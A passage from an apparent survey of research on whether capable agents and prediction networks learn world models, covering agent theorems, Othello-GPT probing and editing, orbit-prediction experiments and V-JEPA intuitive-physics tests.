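A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not influence anything else that affects the payoff. Diagnosis meets this condition, since naming a disease doesn't change it, and so do most classification tasks. Treatment and most robotics tasks don't meet it. Richens and Everitt made this assumption mainly to simplify the proof, and expected the result to hold without it.

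The best decision must also depend on the state of the environment, because if one decision were always best, the agent would not need to learn anything about the environment. The theorem covers "almost all" environments in the same sense as the causal hierarchy theorem. It excludes cases where the numbers balance exactly. For example, X might change how widely Y varies but not its average. If the payoff depends on Y only through that average, X never affects the best decision, so no behaviour could reveal X's effect on Y.

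Richens and Everitt illustrate the result with a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received a treatment. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects. The doctor can't learn about it by making random decisions and seeing who recovers. To keep judging patients well, the doctor has to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms.

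### Agents that reach many multi-step goals

In the second theorem, the environment stays fixed and the goal varies. Richens and colleagues consider an environment with a finite number of states, in which the agent can see the current state and get from any state to any other. By a world model they mean the transition probabilities, which describe the effects of actions by giving how likely each next state is for each state and action.

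A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. A maintenance robot, for instance, might have to either fix a fault step by step or find an engineer and report it. The depth of a goal is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. The theorem covers any agent that achieves each goal up to depth n at least (1 − δ) times as often as the best possible policy. An agent with δ = 0 is optimal, and one with δ = 0.9 may succeed only a tenth as often.

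To find a transition probability, the tester gives the agent either-or goals that force it to bet on an outcome. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, describes these goals in detail. For example, a robot pushes a sticky door that opens with probability P. Its goal is either to turn left and then open the door at most k times in ten pushes, or to turn right and then open it more than k times, so its first turn commits it to one side of the bet.

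If P is 0.7, the chance of at most six openings is 35% and the chance of at most seven is 62%. The best first move is therefore to the right for every k up to 6, and to the left from k = 7 onwards. A tester who sees the switch at 7 can infer that P is between about 0.65 and 0.74. With more pushes the range narrows, which is why agents that can handle longer goals must have more accurate information.

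Richens and colleagues prove that the estimate P̂ recovered in this way satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.5, no failures (δ = 0) and goals of depth 51, the bound is √(0.5 / 50) = 0.1. Reducing it to 0.01 takes a depth of 5,001. An agent with δ = 0.9 has to handle goals of depth 501 for the bound to reach 0.1, so even an unreliable agent must have an accurate model if it handles deep enough goals. But the bound is loose for rare events. With P = 0.01, depth 51 and no failures, it is about 0.02, twice the probability itself. Such an agent might have learned nothing about an outcome that happens once in a hundred tries, which matters if the rare outcomes are the harmful ones.

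Agents whose goals concern only the result of their next action need no such model. Richens and colleagues prove that nobody can determine the transition probabilities, even roughly, from the behaviour of an optimal agent of this kind. For example, to pick the better of two levers, an agent has to know which one works more often, but not how often either works.

They also tested agents that violated the theorem's main assumption. The agents learned from records of random actions in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth and after every amount of training, the agents failed completely at some goals, so δ was 1 and the formula guaranteed nothing. A simplified version of the method still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered goals of greater depth n. This is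 encouraging because real agents also fail at some goals, but a 20-state environment is much simpler than a kitchen or a computer network.

The second theorem recovers less causal knowledge than the first. Transition probabilities describe what the agent's own actions do, but they generally don't determine how two things within the same state affect each other. Suppose pressing a button is always followed by both a lamp and a fan coming on. A robot can plan well with that fact without knowing whether the lamp would stay on if someone else stopped the fan. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with changed environments takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals.

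*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) proves that counterfactuals can't be determined from transition probabilities either. For example, if each of two levers works half the time, those probabilities don't determine whether the second lever would have worked on an occasion when the first failed.

### Decisions that change the environment, and agents that act at random

Later work has removed several of the assumptions. Ceriscioli and Mohan extended the first theorem to agents whose decisions affect their environment, such as a self-driving car whose position changes what other drivers do. The full version, *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025), also covers some tasks with several agents or a sequence of decisions. They identify conditions under which one robust agent is enough to recover the whole causal model and then work out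 the best policies for the other agents. The recovery procedure in their shorter paper assumes that the agent is exactly optimal and that the variables immediately around its decision are known.

The second theorem originally covered only agents that always make the same choice in the same situation, but many trained agents choose partly at random. Cifuentes proves a similar bound for these agents if δ is below one half. This condition is needed because an agent that tosses a coin to choose a side of every bet already succeeds at least half as often as the best policy, even though its choices reveal nothing.

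Cifuentes also shows that much simpler bets are enough. The tester can ask the agent to choose between betting on a run of successes and betting on a run of failures. Suppose an optimal agent would rather bet on one success than on four failures in a row, but would rather bet on three failures in a row than on one success. Then (1 − P)⁴ < P < (1 − P)³, so these two choices place P between 0.276 and 0.318.

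It is also unrealistic to demand that an agent meet a minimum standard on *every* goal, so Nayebi works with average regret over a collection of bets. The key step is to calculate how much an agent loses by betting on the wrong side. If an event has an 80% chance, betting against it succeeds only 20% of the time, a loss of 75% relative to the better bet. If the event has a 51% chance, the loss is about 4%. So an agent whose regret on the 80% bet averages 6% chooses the wrong side at most 8% of the time, but low regret on near coin-flips is very weak evidence that an agent knows anything.

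### When part of the environment is hidden

An agent that can't see the whole state has to remember what it has seen. Nayebi proves that its memory must distinguish certain histories. Suppose the agent sees the same scene after two different histories, and some event is 80% likely after one and 20% likely after the other. If its memory is the same in both cases, it will bet the same way in both and win half the time on average, when it could have won 80% of the time. An agent with low regret on such bets must therefore have a memory that distinguishes the two histories.

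Ordinary bets don't reveal an agent's exact probabilities, because a 60% chance and a 90% chance lead to the same choice. The tester can find the probability by having the agent choose between a bet on the event and lotteries with different known odds, and noting the odds at which its choice switches.

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that the agent knows which change has occurred. It proves that if two versions of an environment require different actions at the same place for the same goal, a near-optimal agent's memory at that place must differ between the two versions.

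They tested this in a small grid where a corridor leads to a fork, with one exit up and one down. In half of the episodes the up and down controls are swapped, and the agent can find out only by trying one. Agents with some form of memory reached the right exit in 75% to 88% of episodes. An agent without memory succeeded in only 19%, although picking a direction and sticking to it would have succeeded in 50%, because it often went back and forth at the fork until time ran out. The shortfall below 50% is a training problem and doesn't follow from the theorem. Training probably limited some of the agents with memory too, since one that was also told whether the controls were swapped still scored only 78%.

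The probe results are clearer. On the first visit to the fork, before any agent had tried the controls, a probe could not detect from the agents' internal activity whether the controls were swapped. After an agent with memory had entered one arm and come back, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time. For the agent without memory, its accuracy stayed at 50%. A second network was trained to predict the next position from one agent's memory and chosen action. At the fork, it was wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always predicting the most common outcome. So the memory contained some information about what the controls would do, but it was far from a complete model.

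### Is the model inside the agent?

Apart from the results on memory, these theorems show what a tester can work out from an agent's behaviour, which may not amount to a model that the agent *has*. Richens and colleagues say their theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model, for planning or anything else, and they make no deeper claim about what the agent knows.

Suppose an enormous lookup table lists the best action for every goal and every history. A tester could extract accurate transition probabilities from it, even though the table contains only actions and does no planning.

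While extending the second theorem to hidden states, Cifuentes found that an agent can be optimal on the tester's goals without observing anything, if those goals refer to the true state of the environment. The agent places the right bet with its first action and then moves at random. Because there is no time limit, it will eventually make all the required attempts. It needs the right probability to place the bet, but it doesn't use that probability to choose its later actions, and it can reach a goal without noticing. As Cifuentes acknowledges, the result might fail if delays were penalised, and it does fail if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe.

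There are good replies to part of this objection. Richens and colleagues use the same procedure for all agents and environments that meet their conditions, and its only input is the agent's choices, so the information it returns about a particular environment must come from the agent. A probe, by contrast, must be trained on the system it examines and may itself contain part of the model. The procedure also recovers the environment's actual transition probabilities. Older theorems in decision theory fit beliefs and preferences to a pattern of choices, but those beliefs need not be true, and the theorems can assign them even to an agent that acts purely at random.

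The number of possible goals also weakens the lookup-table objection. By Cifuentes's count, it grows doubly exponentially with the goals' depth, so no physical system could store an answer for each goal. A network of realistic size that handled all of them would presumably have to compute its answers from something far more compact, which might still look nothing like a list of probabilities. However, the proofs that need only a small set of goals leave more room for memorised answers.

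The memory results come closest to meeting the objection because they concern the agent's internal state, but they show only that this state must differ between certain situations. An agent that meets the conditions seems to contain the information in a world model. As with probes, this doesn't establish whether the agent uses that information when it acts. Experiments on the network's internal activity could help to answer that question. They might also reveal knowledge that the theorems don't cover, since an agent that plans badly can know more than we can infer from its choices.

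### Whether real systems meet the conditions

No current system is known to meet these conditions across the open world. The first theorem requires good decisions under interventions on every relevant variable, and outside a laboratory nobody could list those variables, let alone intervene on each of them. The second assumes a finite environment whose rules never change. Regret is also hard to measure. For example, finishing nine out of ten long tasks doesn't establish that an agent has low regret on the particular bets that the proofs use.

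Several results help narrow this gap. The second theorem needs only about n either-or goals of depth n for each transition probability, and Nayebi's version needs good performance only on average. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still contain part of the causal model, though they don't prove it. Nayebi's results, however, show only that an agent must represent the distinctions its tasks test. If a system reliably chooses well when the right choice depends on a particular causal fact, it must carry information about that fact, but the results don't show that it represents facts that never affected its tasks.

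Another limit is that the theorems show what a capable agent must have learned, but not how it could learn it. For example, the switch and the lamp from earlier agreed in 90% of the records under all three arrangements. If the switch controls the lamp, an agent guessing whether the lamp is on should flip its guess at q = 0.556 in the first lottery of the guessing game. In the other two arrangements, it should never prefer the guess "on". An agent trained only on the records has no evidence for choosing between these policies, so it will choose correctly only if its inductive bias happens to favour the true arrangement.

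Richens and Everitt describe this as a causal discovery problem within the task of adapting to new conditions. If the training data and the learner's biases can't settle the causal structure, as in CoinRun, training can't reliably produce the robust agent that the theorem describes. Richens and colleagues similarly conclude from the second theorem that training a general agent is at least as hard as learning an accurate model of its environment. Where nobody can learn that model in advance, the agent will have to keep learning as it goes.

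### Brooks and intelligence without a model

The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued for the opposite view in his 1991 essay *Intelligence without representation*. As Richens and colleagues summarise it, Brooks held that the world is its own best model, and that intelligent behaviour can emerge from loops of perception and action without any explicit internal representation. Many later agents learned a wide range of tasks without a built-in model. Richens and colleagues conclude that this approach does not avoid the need to learn a model, because an agent that became general enough would have learned one implicitly.

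The disagreement is fairly narrow, because the either-or goals make the agent commit itself before it has seen any results. A robot that could push the door twenty times before choosing a side wouldn't need to know beforehand how often it opens, because it could use the door itself as its model. Brooks's position is strongest for tasks like that, where an agent can act, look and correct itself, and the result about short-sighted agents supports it. His position is much weaker where the first choice has to be right, as in Richens and colleagues' example of an animal that would risk death by experimenting.

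Brooks was also arguing against *explicit* representations, which neither theorem requires. A robot with no map anywhere in its design could be consistent with both his argument and the theorems, as long as a tester could draw an accurate map from its choices.

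## Sequence predictors trained on Othello games and planetary orbits

The theorems show what a tester could infer from an agent's choices, but not what the agent represents internally. They also don't cover networks trained only to predict, which is the way language models are first trained. To study such networks, researchers have trained small ones on sequences whose source they know completely, such as the moves of a board game or the positions of a planet. They can then search inside the network for a representation of the board or the law of gravity.

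People use the term "world model" for at least three different findings in this work. A network's activity may contain the state of the world, such as which discs lie on which squares. The network may also use that state to make its predictions. And it may have learned the rule that produces the sequences, in a form that carries over to new tasks. Evidence for one of these is often cited as evidence for all of them.

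### A network that saw only lists of moves

Two players, black and white, play Othello on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, and the list of moves doesn't show when.

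In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a network called Othello-GPT on such lists. It is an eight-layer transformer, the type of network behind most language models, in which the computation for each item in a sequence can draw on all the earlier items. Each game is treated as a sentence in a vocabulary of 60 words, one for each square that players can fill. The researchers gave the network no information about the rules, the colours of the discs or even which squares are next to each other, such as B4 and C4.

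The main version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, so it could learn which moves are allowed but not which are good. On new games, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained copy. To check that it hadn't just memorised games, Li and colleagues trained another network without any game that opened with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games, but the error rate rose only to 0.02%.

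They then trained probes to read the colour of each square from the network's activity. A linear probe, which can only add up activations with different weights, was wrong at least 20% of the time. A probe with an extra layer was wrong only 1.7% of the time when reading the network's best layer, and about 26% of the time on an untrained network. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, cautions that such a probe may itself have computed the board from a record of the moves. The high error rate on the untrained network is evidence against this but doesn't rule it out, because training might have arranged the record of moves so that the board was easier to compute.

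So Li and colleagues took an unfinished game, picked one disc, and adjusted the network's activity in small steps until the probe classified that disc as the other colour. They had to repeat this at each later layer, because the layers in between partly restored the original board. If the altered board had ten legal moves, for example, they compared these with the ten moves the network ranked highest, and counted the illegal moves it included and the legal ones it missed.

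Over 1,000 such edits, the average number of errors fell from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000 cases, the altered board was one that no legal game can reach, and the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence that the network uses the board to predict moves. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce almost exactly the legal moves for an impossible board, and the network couldn't have learned those moves by memorising games.

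### Mine, yours or empty

The linear probes had failed because they were trained to label squares by colour, while the model represents them relative to the player about to move. In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) trained linear probes to label each square "mine", "yours" or "empty" from that player's viewpoint. These probes were right up to 99.6% of the time, compared with about 75% for linear probes for black and white.

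The relative code suits the task because Othello-GPT predicts moves for black and white in turn, and the condition for a legal move is the same for both, so what matters is whether a disc belongs to the player about to move. Recovering a disc's colour from this code also requires the turn number, since a disc is black if it is "mine" on an odd turn or "yours" on an even one. A linear probe computes a weighted sum, which can't express that either-or condition. About half the squares are occupied in an average position, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed the colours would score about 75%, roughly what the linear colour probes scored.

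Editing became much simpler with the "mine" and "yours" code. Nanda and colleagues turned "yours" into "mine" by adding a fixed vector to the network's activity, and the average number of errors fell to 0.10. Erasing a disc in the same way left an average of 0.02 errors. A linear probe can do very little computing of its own, so its success also largely answers the worry that the probe, rather than the network, worked out the board. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer version of the network.

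A probe could get many squares right while ignoring every flip, because a disc often keeps its original colour. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) calculated how well a probe could score this way and found that the linear probe closed 92% of the gap between that baseline and a perfect score, which shows that the network does track flips.

The Othello network doesn't rely on the full board for every prediction. From about the middle of the game, Nanda and colleagues often found the correct legal moves at an earlier layer than the correct board. Most empty squares are legal moves late in the game, so the network may not need to work out the full board to predict them. Yet editing its internal board changed the predicted moves in late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. The network can apparently reach the same answer in several ways, so removing one may not change its predictions.

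### The same board in other networks

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including versions of GPT-2, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on 20 million random games, every model chose an illegal move less than 0.1% of the time. After 2 million games, the rates were about 8% to 17%. Earlier training on human language didn't help much and often made the models worse. When the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates rose to about 3% to 6%.

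Yuan and Søgaard searched for a linear map that would turn one model's internal activity into another's. The activities matched closely, at up to 99%, even when the procedure had no matching pairs of positions to learn from. This makes it unlikely that the board representation is a quirk of one network or one probe. It is weaker evidence about how the models use that representation, because two networks can hold similar information and do different things with it.

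In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained individual networks on two games at once. In one variant, only the two outermost discs of a trapped line change colour, so the same moves can lead to different boards in the two games. The network represented both games' boards in much the same way, and directions for editing its board representation in one game worked nearly as well in the other. Another pair of games had identical rules but scrambled names for the squares. The network's internal layouts for these two games had a similarity of 0.98 after a rotation, compared with 0.68 for random layouts rotated in the same way. The network had evidently learned something about boards that didn't depend on the squares' names.

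Chawla and colleagues use "world model" to mean a representation of the current state, not of what actions will do. The Othello experiments establish only the first kind of representation.

### A board built from many narrow rules

A person follows a game by updating one board after each move. Nanda and colleagues point out that a transformer would need about as many layers as there are moves to do this, so one with eight layers can't do it for a game of 60 moves. It has to work out the board from the whole list of moves at once.

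Much of this work seems to consist of narrow rules that each cover a few squares. Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, describe an example from earlier research. One neuron (a single unit in the network) becomes active when the last move was A4 and there are discs on B4 and C4. It then shifts the network's representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "belongs to the player who just moved". The rule applies regardless of who owned those discs before, so it is sometimes wrong and other neurons have to outweigh it. It also doesn't apply to the same pattern elsewhere on the board.

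Singh and colleagues looked for such rules automatically. For each neuron, they fitted a decision tree that predicts its activity from a chain of up to four yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move. In the sixth of the network's eight layers, the trees explained more than 70% of the variation in activity for 913 of 2,048 neurons.

They then tested whether the neurons do what the trees describe. For example, when H3 was a legal move because of a diagonal line of discs, they switched off the neurons that respond to that diagonal and measured the probability that the network gave to H3. For squares outside the centre of the board, the probability of the move fell by more than 90% in 34% of cases. When the move was legal because of a different line, switching off the same neurons had this effect in only 8% of cases. So the neurons do roughly what their rules suggest, but in most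 cases something else kept the network predicting the move. Singh and colleagues also note that other research has found mechanisms in the network that carry changes of ownership across many moves and don't consist of rules like these.

If a network's narrow rules together produce the right board, and changing that board changes the predicted moves, then the network represents the board and uses it. But it may lack the general rule of the game, that a trapped line changes colour. That rule holds in every direction and on a board of any size, whereas a rule about A4 to D4 would not help on a larger board. A learner that needs a separate rule for each part of the board also needs examples from each part, which fits the millions of games that Yuan and Søgaard's models required.

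Narrow rules may therefore fail where training examples were scarce. Li and colleagues' other version of Othello-GPT, trained on about 140,000 human games instead of 20 million random ones, predicted an illegal move 5.17% of the time. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) summarises later tests of a network trained on championship games. The network treated a move as legal after one opening but not after another that led to the same board. When researchers replaced even a small fraction of its moves with other legal ones, most of the games it produced became invalid. Human experts play a narrow range of games, so the replacements led to positions unlike those in its training data.

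*A Causal World Model Underlying Next Token Prediction* (Rohekar, Gurwicz and colleagues, 2025) reports similar tests on random games. It uses the weight a network gave each earlier move to infer a causal graph of which moves had made later ones possible. The network was more likely to choose a legal move when this graph was clear. This could mean that the network relies on such a structure, but familiar positions might produce both clearer graphs and better moves.

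Even the network trained on random games is less reliable than its top choices suggest. Cao and colleagues added up the probability it gave to all illegal moves and found that the total grew during the game, reaching 7.1% at move 58. At that point, a program that sampled its moves from these predictions would choose an illegal move about once in 14 tries.

The computer scientist Andrew Ng cited the Othello work as evidence that language models build world models and, to some extent, understand the world. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026), a philosophical paper, accepts that the edits reveal a learned representation that plays a role in prediction, but distinguishes this from the ability to form new ones. A network could be very good at using a map of one board and still be poor at mapping anything else.

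### Testing what carries over to a new task

*What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether what a network learns from prediction carries over to new tasks. A foundation model is a network that developers train once on a large dataset and then adapt to many tasks, usually by fine-tuning, a short period of further training on new examples. A few examples never determine the answers to other cases, so the way a fine-tuned network answers those cases reveals its inductive bias. If it has learned about the Othello board, it should treat two games alike when they have reached the same board position.

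Their inductive bias probe, unlike the probes described so far, doesn't read the network's activity. It works as follows for Othello:

1. Give every board a random label, 0 or 1, so that any two lists of moves leading to the same board have the same label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 lists of moves with their labels.
3. Record the copy's answers for other lists of moves.
4. Repeat the whole procedure with fresh labels and fresh copies, 100 times in all.
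5. Check whether lists that lead to the same board usually get the same answer as each other, and whether lists that lead to different boards often get different answers.

Boards that weren't among the examples have no correct answer, so the test evaluates only the pattern of the network's answers. Both parts of the last step are necessary, because a network that always answers 0 gives equal boards the same answer but fails to distinguish different boards.

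On a scale from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect), the transformer trained on Othello games scored 0.70 for treating equal boards alike and 0.62 for telling different boards apart. A transformer that started the labelling tasks with random weights scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, learning to predict millions of games did not make the network generalise more by the board.

Vafa and colleagues suspected that the transformer was instead treating boards as similar when they had the same legal next moves. Two boards can differ in the colour of a disc yet allow exactly the same moves, and a network that only has to name the next move gains nothing at that moment from telling them apart. The scores supported this: the transformer scored 0.46 at telling different boards apart when their legal moves were the same, and 0.63 when their legal moves differed. The other four types of network they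 tested showed the same pattern. When they fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often got some discs wrong but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

These results are compatible with the edits that changed a network's predicted moves. In a new task, the answers come from the network's last layer, and by then the network may have turned much of its representation of the board into a list of moves. The error of Li and colleagues' best probes rose from 1.7% after the seventh layer to 4.6% after the eighth, which fits this explanation. A network can therefore use information in its middle layers to predict moves without relying on that information in a new task.

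The labelling tasks are also very artificial. No simple rule connects their random labels, and the test used only openings of up to ten moves. Vafa and colleagues tried more natural tasks as well, such as deciding whether black or white has more discs. On that task, the transformer trained on Othello games was right 95.6% of the time, against 75.4% for the one without that training. So the earlier training had left it with information about the board that it could use in a new task. Networks that scored better on the inductive bias probe tended to do better on such tasks, but the strength of this correlation varied widely between tasks, and it was based on only a handful of networks.

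### Accurate orbits and the wrong law of gravity

For their main experiment, Vafa and colleagues turned to the history of astronomy. In the 17th century, Johannes Kepler described how planets move along ellipses, which is enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained those ellipses by a force between any two bodies,

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also applies to falling stones and tides, about which Kepler's ellipses have no implications. The question was whether a network trained on orbits would get from the first kind of knowledge to the second.

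They trained a transformer with 109 million adjustable settings on 10 million simulated solar systems, each with one to ten planets. It learned to predict each planet's next position from the earlier ones. In solar systems it had never seen, its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions (R² above 0.9999). At 100 steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from guessing that the planet would not move.

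The network did much worse on the inductive bias probe. For orbits, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the new tasks asked for simple quantities calculated from these. Vafa and colleagues compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

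The researchers also fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. Given the true forces for 1% of the points in our own solar system, it predicted the others poorly. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems. To find out what law its answers followed, they used symbolic regression, an automatic search for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. Five samples of systems gave five different formulas, all wrong. In one, the force was proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which doesn't depend on distance, whereas under Newton's law doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter. The search was able to find the correct law, since it did so from the oracle's answers in all five samples.

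The five formulas are better evidence that the network had no general law than that it had five particular ones. Vafa and colleagues describe the network as behaving as if it had a different law for each sample, but the same fine-tuned network produced all five sets of answers. A search for a short formula will return one even when the numbers follow no simple law, and small differences between samples can then change which formula it returns.

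The test was arguably unfair. A light planet's path around a heavy sun hardly depends on the planet's own mass, but the force on it does, so the orbits alone would not reveal the force. Vafa and colleagues partly allowed for this by including two force readings from every test orbit in the fine-tuning data, so that only the distance still varied within an orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, where the motion does reveal the masses. The implied law was still wrong, this time with a force proportional to m₁ / eʳ, which at least falls with distance, but far too fast at long range.

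A smaller test used o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, three general language models from 2025. Each received 450 positions from an orbit and the force at ten of them, labelled only as "outcomes", and had to predict the other forces. Most of the results were poor, and none of the models' answers followed Newton's law. The law was certainly in their training text, so they failed to recognise where it applied. The test covered only five solar systems per model, which is a small sample, and much stronger models have since replaced these three.

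### Bins, noise and the length of memory

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) trace the failure to choices in how Vafa and colleagues built and trained the network. The first choice was to divide each position coordinate into 7,000 bins and treat each bin as a separate word. The bins covered 100 astronomical units (one unit is the distance from the Earth to the sun), so each was about 0.014 units wide. Each bin started training with its own random vector, so the network had to learn the order of the bins from the data. At the start, the vectors for bins 3,500 and 3,501 were no more likely to be similar than those for bins 1 and 7,000.

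The network learned this order only roughly. Liu and colleagues searched for the direction in the bins' vectors that best predicted the true coordinate, and it reached an R² of about 0.86. When they drew a circular orbit from the recovered positions, it broke up into four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't represent positions accurately can't accurately calculate distances, or a force that depends on the square of the distance.

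They studied the problem further with a point swinging back and forth along a line. In small networks, the error in the learned map followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × V^1.33 / D^1.15

where V is the number of bins and D the number of training items. Doubling the bins multiplies the error by about 2.5, and doubling the data divides it by only about 2.2. So finer bins need more than proportionally more data. With 7,000 bins, adding data also helped less and less as the dataset grew, and cutting the number of bins to 128 helped far more.

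Vafa and colleagues had also tried giving the network the coordinates as plain numbers, but found that bins worked better. Liu and colleagues explain that plain coordinates did worse because errors compound. To predict far ahead, the network has to use its own earlier predictions as inputs, so a small error at one step causes a larger one at the next. In their tests, the predicted planet often fell into the sun or flew off to infinity. The network had seen only perfect histories in training and had not learned to recover from mistakes. They added random noise to the past positions during training, while still asking for the true next position. With a moderate amount of noise, the predictions stayed on course, and plain coordinates beat bins at every dataset size they tried.

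Even then the network didn't learn forces accurately. It learned ellipses. The choice that made the difference was how many past positions the network could use, its context length. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) × Δt²

The first two terms continue the motion in a straight line, and the last one adds the effect of the acceleration a, which comes from the sun's pull. Suppose a planet circles the sun at distance 1 and speed 1, in units where the acceleration is also 1, and Δt is 0.2. If the planet is now at (1, 0) and was last at (0.98, −0.20), a straight line would take it to (1.02, 0.20). Its true next position is (0.98, 0.20), which is 0.04 closer to the sun along the first axis. This difference is the acceleration times Δt², or 1 × 0.2² = 0.04.

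A network that sees only the last two positions therefore has to work out something very close to the acceleration. A network that sees 100 can fit an ellipse to them and continue the curve. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force and for the size, shape and orientation of the ellipse:

| | Last 2 positions | Last 100 positions |
|---|---|---|
| Force (R²) | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
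| Ellipse (R²) | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |
| Error in predicted positions | higher | lower |

### Does supplying the bias answer the criticism?

The reply shows that an ordinary transformer can represent the force of gravity, and that the original model failed partly because it represented space poorly. Liu and colleagues assumed only that nearby positions are similar, that inputs may contain errors, and that the immediate past determines the next step. They didn't build in the inverse-square law or even the idea of a force. Physicists make the last of the three assumptions about many systems besides planets, so it doesn't necessarily give the network the answer.

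Vafa and colleagues argued that accurate prediction doesn't by itself lead a network to the law behind the data, and the reply by Liu and colleagues supports them on this point. The network given 100 positions predicted better than the one given two, because fitting a whole curve averages out noise, but it represented the force less well. Somebody who knew only the prediction errors would have chosen the longer context and got a network that fits Kepler's ellipses. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's equation of motion needs two positions. They conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model, by which they mean a model that captures the mechanism.

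Their repair also relies on the sun having the same mass throughout their data, so that a planet's position alone determines its acceleration. Vafa and colleagues varied the sun's mass between 0.5 and 5 times that of our own. Two positions are enough to calculate where a planet is and how fast it is moving, but calculating how hard its sun pulls takes at least three. A network with a context of two positions would fail on those solar systems however well it was trained.

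The two papers also rely on different evidence. One uses linear probes to show that the force can be read accurately from the network's activity, while the other, by Vafa and colleagues, tests what a network does with a new task. In Othello, the board could be read almost perfectly from a network's activity, yet the network still tended to generalise according to which moves were legal. A high probe score for force therefore doesn't guarantee that a network would apply Newton's law to any task other than predicting the next position.

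A more direct test would be to intervene on the planet. A network that fits ellipses and one that computes forces would make the same predictions for an undisturbed orbit and differ only after a disturbance. If the speed of a planet circling at distance 1 were suddenly halved, Newton's law would put it on a long, narrow ellipse that passes within about 0.14 of the sun. Liu and colleagues' training data included ellipses of that size and shape, so the network given two positions should follow the new path as soon as both positions come from after the change. At that point, nearly all the positions given to the 100-position network would still come from the old circle. Liu and colleagues speculate that a network that has learned the mechanism would cope better with conditions far outside its training data.

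## Video models and physical events

The networks in the orbit experiments received each planet's position, but a network that learns from video receives only the pixels in each frame. It has to learn that there are objects, that they still exist when something hides them, and that they can't pass through each other. Psychologists call this kind of knowledge intuitive physics. Some of it is causal, such as what happens when one object hits, blocks or supports another.

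### A test borrowed from infant research

Infants can't answer questions, so psychologists measure how long infants look at things. In a violation-of-expectation test, an infant sees two nearly identical scenes, one of which contains something impossible. A ball might roll behind a screen in both scenes but come out the other side in only one. If infants look longer when the ball doesn't reappear, psychologists infer that the infants expected it to go on existing.

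*Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (Garrido, Ballas and colleagues, 2025) applies this kind of test to V-JEPA, a video model developed at Meta. V-JEPA learns from videos with large parts missing. One network, the encoder, turns the visible parts into lists of numbers, together called a representation. A second network, the predictor, uses this representation to predict the representation of the missing parts.

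V-JEPA therefore never has to predict pixels. In a video of a tree in the wind, nobody could predict the position of every leaf, but a model that predicts pixels is penalised for each one it misplaces. V-JEPA can learn to represent the tree without the exact position of each leaf. It could also make prediction easy by giving every video the same representation, but that would be useless. To discourage this, V-JEPA takes its prediction targets from a second copy of the encoder, whose weights slowly follow those of the first.

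To test the trained model, Garrido and colleagues showed it the start of a video and compared its prediction for the next frames with the encoder's representation of what actually came next:

surprise = average of |predicted representation − actual representation|

Suppose the representation has only two numbers and the model predicts (0.8, 0.3). If the ball reappears and the encoder gives (0.7, 0.3), the "surprise", which is just the prediction error, is 0.05. If the ball doesn't reappear and the encoder gives (0.1, 0.6), the surprise is 0.5. The model passes a pair of videos if its surprise is greater for the impossible one, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The model had no training on this task or on any of the test videos.

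V-JEPA picked out the impossible video in 98% of pairs on the IntPhys benchmark, 66% on GRASP and 62% on InfLevel. A model that predicts pixels (VideoMAEv2) and two language models that accept video (Qwen2-VL and Gemini 1.5 Pro) did little better than untrained networks. These are best-case figures for every model, because the researchers chose the length of the opening clip that gave the highest score for each type of event.

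The averages combine very different results for different types of event. In a more detailed analysis, a smaller V-JEPA did much better than untrained networks at detecting when an object had vanished (85.7% against 51.4% on IntPhys) or lacked support (98.1% against 58.4% on GRASP). It showed no significant gain on collisions or on solidity, meaning that solid objects can't pass through each other. On gravity, it did better on one benchmark but not another. So the model did worst where the outcome depends on how two objects affect each other. Garrido and colleagues suggest that such interactions may be too rare in the training videos, that the model's clips of three or four seconds may be too short, or that a learner may need to handle objects itself.

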